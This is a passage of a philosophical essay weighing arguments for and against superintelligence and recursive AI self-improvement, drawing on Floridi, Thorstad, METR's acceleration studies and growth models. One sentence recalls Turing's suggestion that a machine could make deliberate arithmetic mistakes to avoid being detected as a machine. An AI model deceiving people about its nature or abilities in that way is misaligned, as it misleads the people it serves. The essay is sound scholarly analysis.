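Many critics answered that the man is only one part of a system, and that the man, the book and the baskets together understand Chinese. Searle replied that the man could learn the book by heart and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant. A critic can insist without contradiction that the same head would then contain a second mind that does know Chinese, but this is hard to believe for anyone who isn't already convinced. Other critics suggested putting the computer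 into a robot with cameras and arms, so that it could connect words with things. Searle replied that the cameras would only send the man more symbols.

In an interview that Public Seminar published in 2025, Floridi called Searle "absolutely right" and said the criticism still applies to today's neural networks. But even if both men are right, the argument puts no limit on what a computer can do, because Searle assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. He could equally have imagined a rulebook that lets the man in the room produce better physics than any physicist without understanding any of it.

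### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began attacking the claims of AI researchers in the 1960s, doubted machines' performance as well as their understanding. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that human skill depends on having a body and on a sense of what matters in a situation, and that programmers can't write either down as rules. Researchers treated each small success as a step towards human intelligence, which Dreyfus compared to climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon. Floridi applies the same image to people who fear that car-parking software will develop into a mind of its own, and says the treetop is "the end of the journey".

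The image is a good warning against assuming that early success will continue, but it doesn't show which methods will fall short of superintelligence. Dreyfus was largely right about the rule-based programs of his day, which engineers later abandoned for most purposes in favour of systems that learn from examples. Whether those systems will also fall short depends on how far the same method keeps working as tasks become harder and more varied.

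Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith say that no method will work. Their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* argues that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let a computer do what it does.
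3. A computer can only run what mathematics can express, so no computer will have human intelligence.

They call a system complex if its parts keep changing how they affect one another, it constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, and its behaviour depends on its history and context. Statistics about such a system's past therefore don't reliably predict its future. They apply this to machine learning too, because a trained network is a mathematical model that works only if new cases resemble the ones it learned from. Human conversation keeps producing situations that no earlier sample represents, so they expected computers would never master it.

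The second premise may well be true of exact models. Nobody can predict the weather on a given day next year, but a simulation can produce a realistic day of weather. To converse like a human, a machine likewise doesn't need to predict what a particular person will say. The conclusion also assumes that a machine must copy the brain to match it, but engineers built aircraft without modeling a bird's muscles. Experiments can test the remaining claim, that learning from past examples will fail in open-ended situations.

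Floridi says only that true AI is implausible. One argument for expecting it, which Chalmers has also used, is that engineers should be able to do what evolution has done. Floridi replied in 2024 that nature also made the solar system, yet nobody concludes that people could build one, and that people might come to understand the brain without ever being able to make one. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks success is guaranteed. The comparison is less apt, though, because size is the main obstacle to building a solar system, and a brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms.

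### Agency without intelligence

Floridi has his own explanation of how computers can do so well without understanding anything. Until recently, he says, anything that could complete a complicated task had some intelligence, even if only as much as a cat uses to catch a mouse. Computers, he argues, have separated this ability from intelligence. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) applies this idea to ChatGPT and similar programs: "We have liberated agency from intelligence."

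Floridi counts something as an agent of this new kind if it acts on the world and responds to it, learns from the results, and can change its own rules accordingly. A wave changes the beach but learns nothing. A person does all three and also understands what is going on. AI falls between the two, and Floridi thinks it is the first thing humanity has met that does. But in his 2014 review of Floridi's book, Searle denied that computers have any agency of their own.

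Floridi explains the thesis with a household example. A guest who finds clean plates on the table can't tell whether Floridi or a dishwasher washed them, but it doesn't follow that the two work in the same way, or that the dishwasher is anything like Floridi. Likewise, a reader who can't tell a chatbot's poem from a person's has learned nothing about how the chatbot wrote it.

His jigsaw example shows how this could work. Suppose an AI system is assembling a million-piece puzzle on a transparent screen while a person watches from the other side. The system works from the back, where every piece is white, and gets the puzzle right by matching the pieces' outlines alone, through millions of trials. The person sees Raphael's *School of Athens* take shape and concludes that the system must know which pieces are sky and which are philosophers, although it has never seen the picture.

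He illustrates what is missing with a chess program that keeps playing in a burning building because it has no other skill and no idea of its surroundings. But a more general system needs a different example. If someone mentions a fire alarm to a chatbot in the middle of a game, it will probably advise them to leave. The chess example shows how narrow some software is, which is a separate matter from whether software understands anything.

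Floridi says that machines without intelligence would ordinarily fail, so people adapt the world to them, which he calls "enveloping". Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of his book explains that a dishwasher succeeds because it works inside a closed box with racks, hot water and detergent. Washing up at a kitchen sink would be much harder for a robot. A driverless car similarly relies on digital maps, satellites and painted lines, and may fail on an unmarked track. Floridi worries that people will end up living in an environment built to suit machines.

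Floridi's recent work repeats the thesis with few changes. In *Esto no es inteligencia*, the Spanish edition of a book published in Italian in 2025, Floridi (2026) expects that people will one day use "AI" as they now use "horsepower", without taking the word literally. In a lecture that Moritz College of Law announced as *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, he proposed that people stop debating whether AI really thinks and ask what kind of agent it is.

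### Borrowed meaning

In December 2025 Floridi and two groups of co-authors set out in more detail what language models lack. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé 2025) discusses the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols come to be about things in the world. People connect the word "snow" with snow by seeing and touching it, and by having to justify what they say about it to others. A language model has only the texts people have written. It learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé conclude that the models avoid the grounding problem by using words that humans have already connected with the world.

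They express success as a relation between two sets. For a person in some situation *h* who wants to know something, let *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*) be everything that an ideally well-informed human could conclude from reliable texts, and let *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) be everything that the model's answer asserts when a human reads it. The model succeeds if

*P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*)

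which means that it asserts nothing outside the human set. If it adds even one such statement, it has "hallucinated". Air Canada's chatbot did so when it invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers. By the same definition, the chatbot of the payments company Klarna failed when a customer asked for help with programming and got it, because the correct answer wasn't in the company's own documents.

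Klarna's case shows why Floridi and colleagues' scheme is of little use for judging superintelligence. The scheme uses the ideal human as its standard, so a model can fall short of the standard or meet it but never exceed it. A true discovery that the ideal human could not have worked out would count as a hallucination. Floridi and colleagues define a hallucination by its lack of support and grant that it may be true by another benchmark. The scheme is a reasonable way to check a customer-service chatbot, but it can't show that machines will never know more than people do.

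Some philosophers think that the relations among a model's internal states amount to a kind of meaning, because a concept's role in reasoning is at least part of what it means. Floridi and colleagues accept that these relations exist but deny that they are meaning, because they imitate the roles concepts play in human reasoning, and those roles rest on experience. They think robots and models that process images may be partial exceptions.

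The other paper, *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025), makes a claim about performance. It compares language models with people who reason by abduction, which means going from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Told that Alice found Bob unconscious beside a spilt cup of coffee, a model may suggest that he slipped and hit his head, or that he fainted and dropped the cup, and then pick the more likely explanation. Floridi and his colleagues say that the model has only reproduced the pattern of explanations in human writing. Without extra tools, it never tests its hypotheses against the world, and it tends to guess where a careful person would ask for more information.

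They then take up the objection that models sometimes beat people at reasoning tests. They compare such a model to a student who has seen many worked solutions and recognizes the format of a new problem. If the format changes, people can adapt, but the model may fail. They write that "the facade can crack" in "truly novel situations" or in logical puzzles that take many steps. Unlike the dishwasher example, this argument gives a reason to expect that machines without understanding will stop improving at some level.

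### What the explosion argument needs

The usual reply is that Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by its performance and did not require understanding. A machine that understood nothing would meet his definition if it discovered better medicines, wrote better software and planned better campaigns than any human. Floridi could still say that it was no cleverer than a toaster, but he admits that if someone defines thinking as getting better results, the disagreement is only about words.

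Floridi also conceded in 2022 that he expected machines to perform "more and more tasks", including some beyond human abilities. He jokes that people who say AI has a little intelligence and is gaining more are only adding zeros to zero, because it has none. But Good's argument is about success at tasks, which by Floridi's own account is above zero and growing.

An intelligence explosion needs machines to surpass people at one particular task, designing AI systems. Chalmers had already restated the argument without the word "intelligence", in terms of an ability such as programming. If Floridi is right that successful action doesn't require intelligence, he has removed the most natural objection to the explosion, which is that machines will fail at this task because they lack intelligence.

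One of Floridi's own examples is DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which became better at the board game Go than any human by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. He compares it to two knives sharpening each other, and concludes that people can disregard apocalyptic visions of AI because the program differs from a human player as a dishwasher differs from a person washing dishes. But a dishwasher doesn't get better at washing dishes. Tools that improve themselves without understanding anything are much closer to what Good had in mind.

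The concession still falls short of what Good's argument requires, because a list of "more and more tasks" can grow for ever without including the task the argument depends on. Enveloping gives Floridi a reason to think it won't be included. If machines succeed only where people have prepared the environment for them, they should do worst at the frontier of research, where nobody knows in advance what to prepare. In *Esto no es inteligencia*, Floridi writes that our intelligence sets the limit to artificial agency.

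This is probably the best argument his thesis offers against superintelligence, but it fits AI research less well than most other work, because in much of that research a computer can run a new program and score it automatically. Scoring is harder when the task is to decide which question deserves an experiment. If machines begin to help with their own design, human intelligence alone no longer sets the limit. They clearly don't need to understand anything to help with it, though whether they can do it well enough to cause runaway growth is a separate question.

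### An uneaten aubergine

In July 2013 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that many people in AI expected a computer to pass the Turing test within five years. Floridi responded with a bet, promising to eat his aubergine if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test competition, in that time. No program did. In 2022 he complained that all programs kept failing in the same way, with tricks from the 1960s, and that the judges sometimes helped them by asking questions such as "do you like ice cream?", to which any answer is uninformative.

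Early in 2023, Floridi asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, and it did not answer "Laura". "Forget passing the Turing Test", he wrote, but he added that such errors tend to disappear as the models improve.

Two years later, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran the test in the form Turing had proposed. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person in 73 per cent of cases. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23 per cent, so they were not choosing at random.

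GPT-4.5 got this score only when Jones and Bergen told it to play a rather shy young person who knew internet slang. Without those instructions, the same model scored 36 per cent. The model's knowledge was the same in both conditions, so the test measures the ability to seem human at least as much as it measures intelligence.

Floridi had won his bet long before this result. He can accept the result without changing his mind about understanding, because he had always called passing the test necessary but not sufficient for intelligence. But he can no longer cite the machines' failure as evidence, as he did in 2022. The result is more awkward for Landgrebe and Smith, who thought no computer could hold a conversation. Five minutes is short, though, and they could fairly ask for a longer conversation.

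Passing the Turing test is probably not necessary for superintelligence, since a superintelligence might fail by answering too well. A machine that answered every question instantly and correctly would reveal that it was not human. Turing saw this in 1950 and suggested that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to avoid discovery.

### Theorems and freelance jobs

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. They define general intelligence as breadth across many fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth in each. They don't require perfection, since no human is perfect. According to Johnson, they sort the evidence into three levels. The first requires ordinary literacy and conversation. The second requires gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level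 problem-solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few humans ever make. They judged that the best language models had reached the first two levels.

Mathematical results later that year bear on the third. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed in a plane. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

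On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures of the field in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only the year before. By the next day the proof was also in Lean, a computer language that lets software check every step. OpenAI published both versions that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

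These proofs are hard to reconcile with the comparison to a student who recognizes the format of a problem. No text contained the solutions, because nobody had found them. Floridi and his co-authors could reply that the models recombined methods from human papers. That may well be true, but mathematicians also build on each other's methods. They could also object that the models had outside help from Lean, since they think needing such tools proves that a language model doesn't reason by itself. But for Good's purposes, a machine and its tools count together, as a mathematician and her notebook do.

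Mathematics, however, is an almost perfect envelope. Its rules are explicit, everything that matters can be written as text, and software can check a proof. Success in mathematics shows great depth in one field but is little evidence of breadth. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus objects for a similar reason to inferring general intelligence from benchmarks, which test particular abilities under controlled conditions.

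The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to ordinary work. It tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, game design and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent. Two other recent models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent.

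| Evidence | Result | What it shows about breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test, 2025 | Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of cases | Wide but shallow: any topic, for five minutes |
| Unit distance and local smoothing, 2026 | AI settled two open problems | Little: research-level depth in one field with strict rules |
| Remote Labor Index, 2025–26 | From 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year | Growing: many kinds of paid computer work, though most projects still fail |

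The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent is the best of these answers to Dreyfus's image, because nobody adapted the world to the machines to achieve it. They worked from the files and instructions that clients had given to people. But Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, and the best agent still fell short of the professional on nearly 59 per cent of these jobs. The index also leaves out physical work and jobs, such as tutoring, that require working with a client throughout. A system can evidently be superhuman at proving theorems and unreliable as a freelance designer, much as Kelly expected when he denied that intelligence is a single scale.

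### What clean dishes cannot show

None of these results can settle whether the machines understand anything, but Chen and colleagues think they are good evidence of understanding. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that people infer understanding in others from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. They want the same standard for machines.

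The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in a comment on Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table could in principle hold a good reply to every possible message, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. How an answer was produced is therefore part of the evidence of intelligence. A shopper can usually recognize fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that the shop also sells convincing imitations. Similarly, it is reasonable to infer understanding from a human's conversation but to withhold that inference for a machine built to produce human-like text.

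Maudlin's argument is a reason not to treat behaviour as proof. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, likewise traces the claim that AGI has arrived to functionalism, a theory that identifies a mind by what it does. But the table is a poor model of the machines that proved theorems in 2026. Somebody would have to find the proof of an open conjecture before putting it into a table, whereas those machines found the proof themselves, whether or not they understood it.

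Floridi's dishwasher example also exposes a difficulty in his position. He told Public Seminar that the outcome reveals "nothing, and I mean nothing" about the process behind it. If that is true at every level of performance, then a machine without understanding could reach any level, and its lack of understanding is no reason to doubt that superintelligence will come. If some level requires understanding, as the prediction about novel problems suggests, then reaching that level would show that a machine understood. Floridi can defend either view, but only the second view gives him an argument against the first dogma, and it requires him to say which tasks a machine without understanding will never do.

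## Would self-improvement run away or level off?

Even if machines can design better machines, their progress might slow over time. Floridi illustrates this with a joke from *The Economist* about the growth of turkeys. The average turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and over 30 pounds by 2014. If that growth continued, turkeys would be as big as humans in 150 years and far bigger than the planet within 6,000. The arithmetic is about right, even though the growth rate is only 1 per cent a year.

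Floridi's point is that growth often follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly exponential at first, then slows and finally goes flat. He expects the same of computer chips, because their components can only get so small before they melt. The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(1 − *A*/*L*)

Here *L* is the limit. When *A* is 1 per cent of *L*, the bracket equals 0.99, so growth is barely slower than exponential. When *A* reaches half of *L*, its percentage growth rate has halved, and after that each year adds less than the one before.

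It is very hard to tell from the early part of a logistic curve where it will level off, because a quantity at 1 per cent of its limit grows almost exactly like one at a millionth of its limit. Breeders know roughly how much weight a turkey's legs can carry, but nobody knows the equivalent limit for machine intelligence. A curve that levelled off at a thousand times the human level would still bring everything Good predicted.

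The turkey joke works better against Kurzweil, who predicts dates by extrapolating curves, although he expects a new technology to take over whenever an old one levels off. Good, however, gave a reason why growth would lead to more growth. A bigger turkey is no better at breeding turkeys, but a better AI researcher may be better at producing AI researchers. Whether growth runs away depends on how strong that feedback is compared with whatever slows it down.

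### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad has made the most detailed case that the feedback is too weak. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that a long period of accelerating growth would then leave machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than the average person.

He first argues that growth like this is so unusual that the hypothesis starts with a low probability, and its defenders need many excellent reasons to raise it. He even thinks it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false. AI researchers are less sure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, cites a survey in which the median researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth two years after machines reach a high level of intelligence.

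A reader commenting on *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputed that accelerating growth is unusual. The reader cited work suggesting that economic growth has been hyperbolic over the long run, in which case further acceleration would continue the pattern. But population growth also looked hyperbolic, and the United Nations now expects the world's population to stop rising this century.

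Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up with Moore's law only by spending far more on labour and equipment.

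Thorstad doubts that AI researchers would escape this trend. He concedes that they would master a large body of existing knowledge more easily than humans do, but he thinks the difficulty lies mainly in the problem, so changing the researcher will not remove it.

Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects some parts of AI development to be hard to speed up, because computer scientists have already worked on methods such as search for decades, and because mines, factories and power stations take time to build. He concludes that a single bottleneck is enough to halt an intelligence explosion. But the tenfold speedup in his own example would still fit a decade of research progress into a year, which most people would consider explosive.

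He also points to physical constraints. Circuits overheat when too much energy passes through them, a new chip factory costs billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits apply mainly to hardware, and software has improved a great deal within them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Software must have limits too, but no one knows how close they are.

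The last of the five reasons is that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence lags this far behind computing power, even exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware or software to improve faster than exponentially.

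How much this proves depends on the scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and an extra 400 points means roughly ten times better odds against the same opponent. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already warned that his argument would work on some scales of intelligence and fail on others. Thorstad replies that believers should supply their own measure that shows steady exponential improvement, and he says none of them has.

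### What Chalmers and Bostrom had not shown

Thorstad then uses these reasons against the two best-known philosophical defences of the hypothesis. One, by Chalmers, compares Turing with an average person. Thorstad answers that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. A sceptic can accept that returns were high in the 1940s and still expect them to fall.

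He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. Chalmers could restate the argument in terms of design ability alone, but then it isn't obvious that Turing's machines had any design ability, or that Turing had only slightly more of it than the average person.

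Bostrom gave five reasons to think that improving an AI would stay easy. Thorstad finds three of them plausible, but says that they show only a burst of quick gains:

- Engineers could simplify the first computer emulation of a human brain so that it runs faster. Bostrom himself admits that such improvements may soon bring diminishing returns.
- They could train a system on much more material, such as the whole Library of Congress. Humanity already has that library, Thorstad replies, and it "has only taken us so far".
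- They could run the system on better or more numerous computers. Hardware has already improved enormously without any explosion.

Bostrom's other two suggestions are that one clever insight in software might be enough, and that a system might become good enough at general reasoning to start improving itself rapidly. Thorstad says these merely restate what Bostrom needs to prove. He also objects to Bostrom's 18-month calculation, on the grounds that doubling the number of transistors does not double intelligence.

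These answers succeed against the arguments they address. Neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had much data on how AI research responds to more effort, so neither could show that growth would keep accelerating. But the weakness of their arguments is not evidence that growth would level off, and researchers have since begun to measure the feedback directly.

### Less than infinity

Thorstad's critics mostly reply by defending weaker claims. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that recursive self-improvement could plausibly change what language models can do within a short time, and by enough to matter for safety.

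Tom Davidson, of the research organization Forethought, and a co-author take a similar approach in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying and much easier to defend. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about growth in machine learning and a new mathematical model.

In the discussion of his paper, Thorstad wrote that he insists on sustained growth because without it the result would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly like crossing the event horizon of a black hole. A reader replied that the break in history comes when humans stop being the most intelligent agents, and that a few days of rapid growth might be enough to cause this.

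Even a temporary speedup in AI research seems to be a safety concern. Suppose that research went ten times faster for two years and then returned to normal. There would be no mathematical singularity, and Kurzweil's account of continuing acceleration would be wrong, but governments would have two years to deal with twenty years of change. Slower growth also doesn't refute the dogma of arrival that Floridi attributes to singularitarians, because superintelligence could result from decades of ordinary progress.

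### The condition for a runaway

The growth model that Chan and colleagues use makes the dispute more exact. With AI doing all the research, the percentage growth rate of software quality, *A*, depends on the gap between λ (how much extra effort helps) and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find). It is proportional to

*A*^(λ − β)

Every time *A* doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ − β). If λ − β is 0.2, growth becomes 15 per cent faster, so the next doubling takes 13 per cent less time. If λ − β is −0.2, the next doubling takes 15 per cent more time. Assuming that the first doubling takes a year:

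| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain | If the formula held for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 per cent shorter | About 6 years | Infinite after less than 8 years |
| 0 | The same length | 10 years | Exponential growth |
| −0.2 | 15 per cent longer | About 20 years | Growth slows but never stops |

If ideas merely get harder to find, as in the last row, growth slows but never stops. Floridi's S-shaped curve levels off only if there is a limit that no amount of research can move, so Thorstad's physical constraints and his point about ideas need separate evidence.

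Thorstad's examples from drugs, farming and chips show that β is greater than zero, but a runaway requires only that β be smaller than λ. The reader who cited the economic record made the same objection, that progress accelerates if the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, even though each doubling is harder than the last.

The semiconductor figures pass this test. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, improvement would easily have run away. Thorstad can still deny that twice as many transistors means twice as much research, but then his case depends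 on the slow growth of performance, and the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity adds little to it.

Estimates for software are closer to the threshold for accelerating growth. The Google DeepMind plan relies on what it calls the most detailed study so far, by Erdil and colleagues, and concludes that returns to software research may be high enough for hyperbolic growth but that the evidence isn't conclusive. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson also estimated returns from the historical record. Cunningham and colleagues cite this report and the Erdil study as finding that better algorithms alone don't speed up further research enough for growth to accelerate, and that acceleration would require some additional feedback, such as AI systems joining the research.

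### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure that additional feedback at its present strength, while people still do much of the research. Most of them are economists, and Cunningham works at METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI systems. Their calculation has three links:

- **From effort to algorithms.** Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 per cent more effort eventually brings about 1 per cent more efficiency.
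- **From algorithms to capability.** They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. An extra 1 per cent of efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
- **From capability back to effort.** Each extra point has added about 9 per cent to research productivity since coding agents appeared. This is a rough figure that relies on what engineers report about their own productivity.

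Multiplying the three gives 1 × 0.065 × 9, or about 0.6. If a company adds 1 per cent to its research effort, the resulting better models contribute another 0.6 per cent, which leads to a further 0.3 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 per cent. So AI can more than double the effect of human research without any runaway. For growth to sustain its own acceleration, the product would have to exceed 1, so each point on the index would have to add at least 15 per cent to research productivity.

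The paper stresses how uncertain its answer is, and changing one input can reverse it. One estimate it lists, which covers all of AI development, has algorithms becoming ten times more efficient each year instead of three. If only that figure changes, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop is already above it. But research effort may also have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

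Cunningham and colleagues think that the 9 per cent has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Their result is also compatible with Chan and colleagues' more explosive one, which assumes that AI does all the research, because a loop that is too weak to sustain itself while humans do half the work can be strong enough once AI does all of it.

### Has progress sped up?

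Thorstad asked for a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and METR's "time horizon" is one. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR originally found that this length doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on an update from early 2026, it has doubled about every three and a half months for more recent models, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

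The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year. The time horizon once grew more slowly than that, as Thorstad would expect, but now grows faster. This is the best available reply to his claim that performance always lags behind computing power, but it is incomplete because better algorithms also contributed, and because the tasks are mostly in software and have clear answers.

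More direct evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica summarizes the other findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

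That last finding bears on Thorstad's third reason, though a year is short compared with the growth he is arguing about. The speed-up itself is uncertain. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

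The evidence also suggests that bottlenecks slow the loop without stopping it. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this increase implies coding agents make an individual researcher more than twice as productive. If so, much of the extra code does not lead to more research, and the pace of progress at the company has roughly doubled.

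METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist accepts the doubling but denies that AI caused it, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that has continued since that year. OpenAI's pace of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful answers). Coding agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's pace doubled about a year later, and nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same improvement arriving late. The industry is not now moving at four times its original speed,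 as it should be if the second doubling had built on the first.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks that other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Nostalgebraist describes steady progress before and after a single jump, which is also what one would expect if Cunningham and colleagues are right about the strength of the loop. A runaway should produce a second speed-up, and then a third after a shorter interval. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of the four measures around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth measure, which showed no change, comes from a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not concentrated on.

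### A sevenfold break in the curve

Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

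This overturns a recent argument against self-improvement in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which cited the smooth course of training loss, with "no break or acceleration", as evidence that self-improvement was not happening. The speedup also bears on two of Thorstad's reasons. Progress should have slowed if ideas were getting steadily harder to find, and the usual formulas for how loss responds to computing power also predict smaller and smaller gains, but progress sped up.

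But something other than self-improvement could have caused the break in the curve. gw (2026) offers one such explanation in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the break came from a backlog of ordinary human work arriving together with a stock of unused computing power. The data fit this well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The recent pace looks more dramatic in comparison with such a slow period. The same post reports that Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the sample of unseen text is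 small.

Broader capability indices show no matching break. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, models became far more useful while their loss hardly moved, although loss can also improve without a matching gain in useful work. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested, as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer written reasoning.

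Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in reply to OpenAI's. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. So the break in OpenAI's curve is no evidence about whether ideas for that stage are getting harder to find.

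### Can AI do the whole job?

The runaway condition assumes that AI does all the research, and the evidence that it can is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that in AI companies' own tests, models generally did better at optimization problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on them. But the models had low success rates at complex debugging. Benchmark problems also differ from those researchers face when training a real language model.

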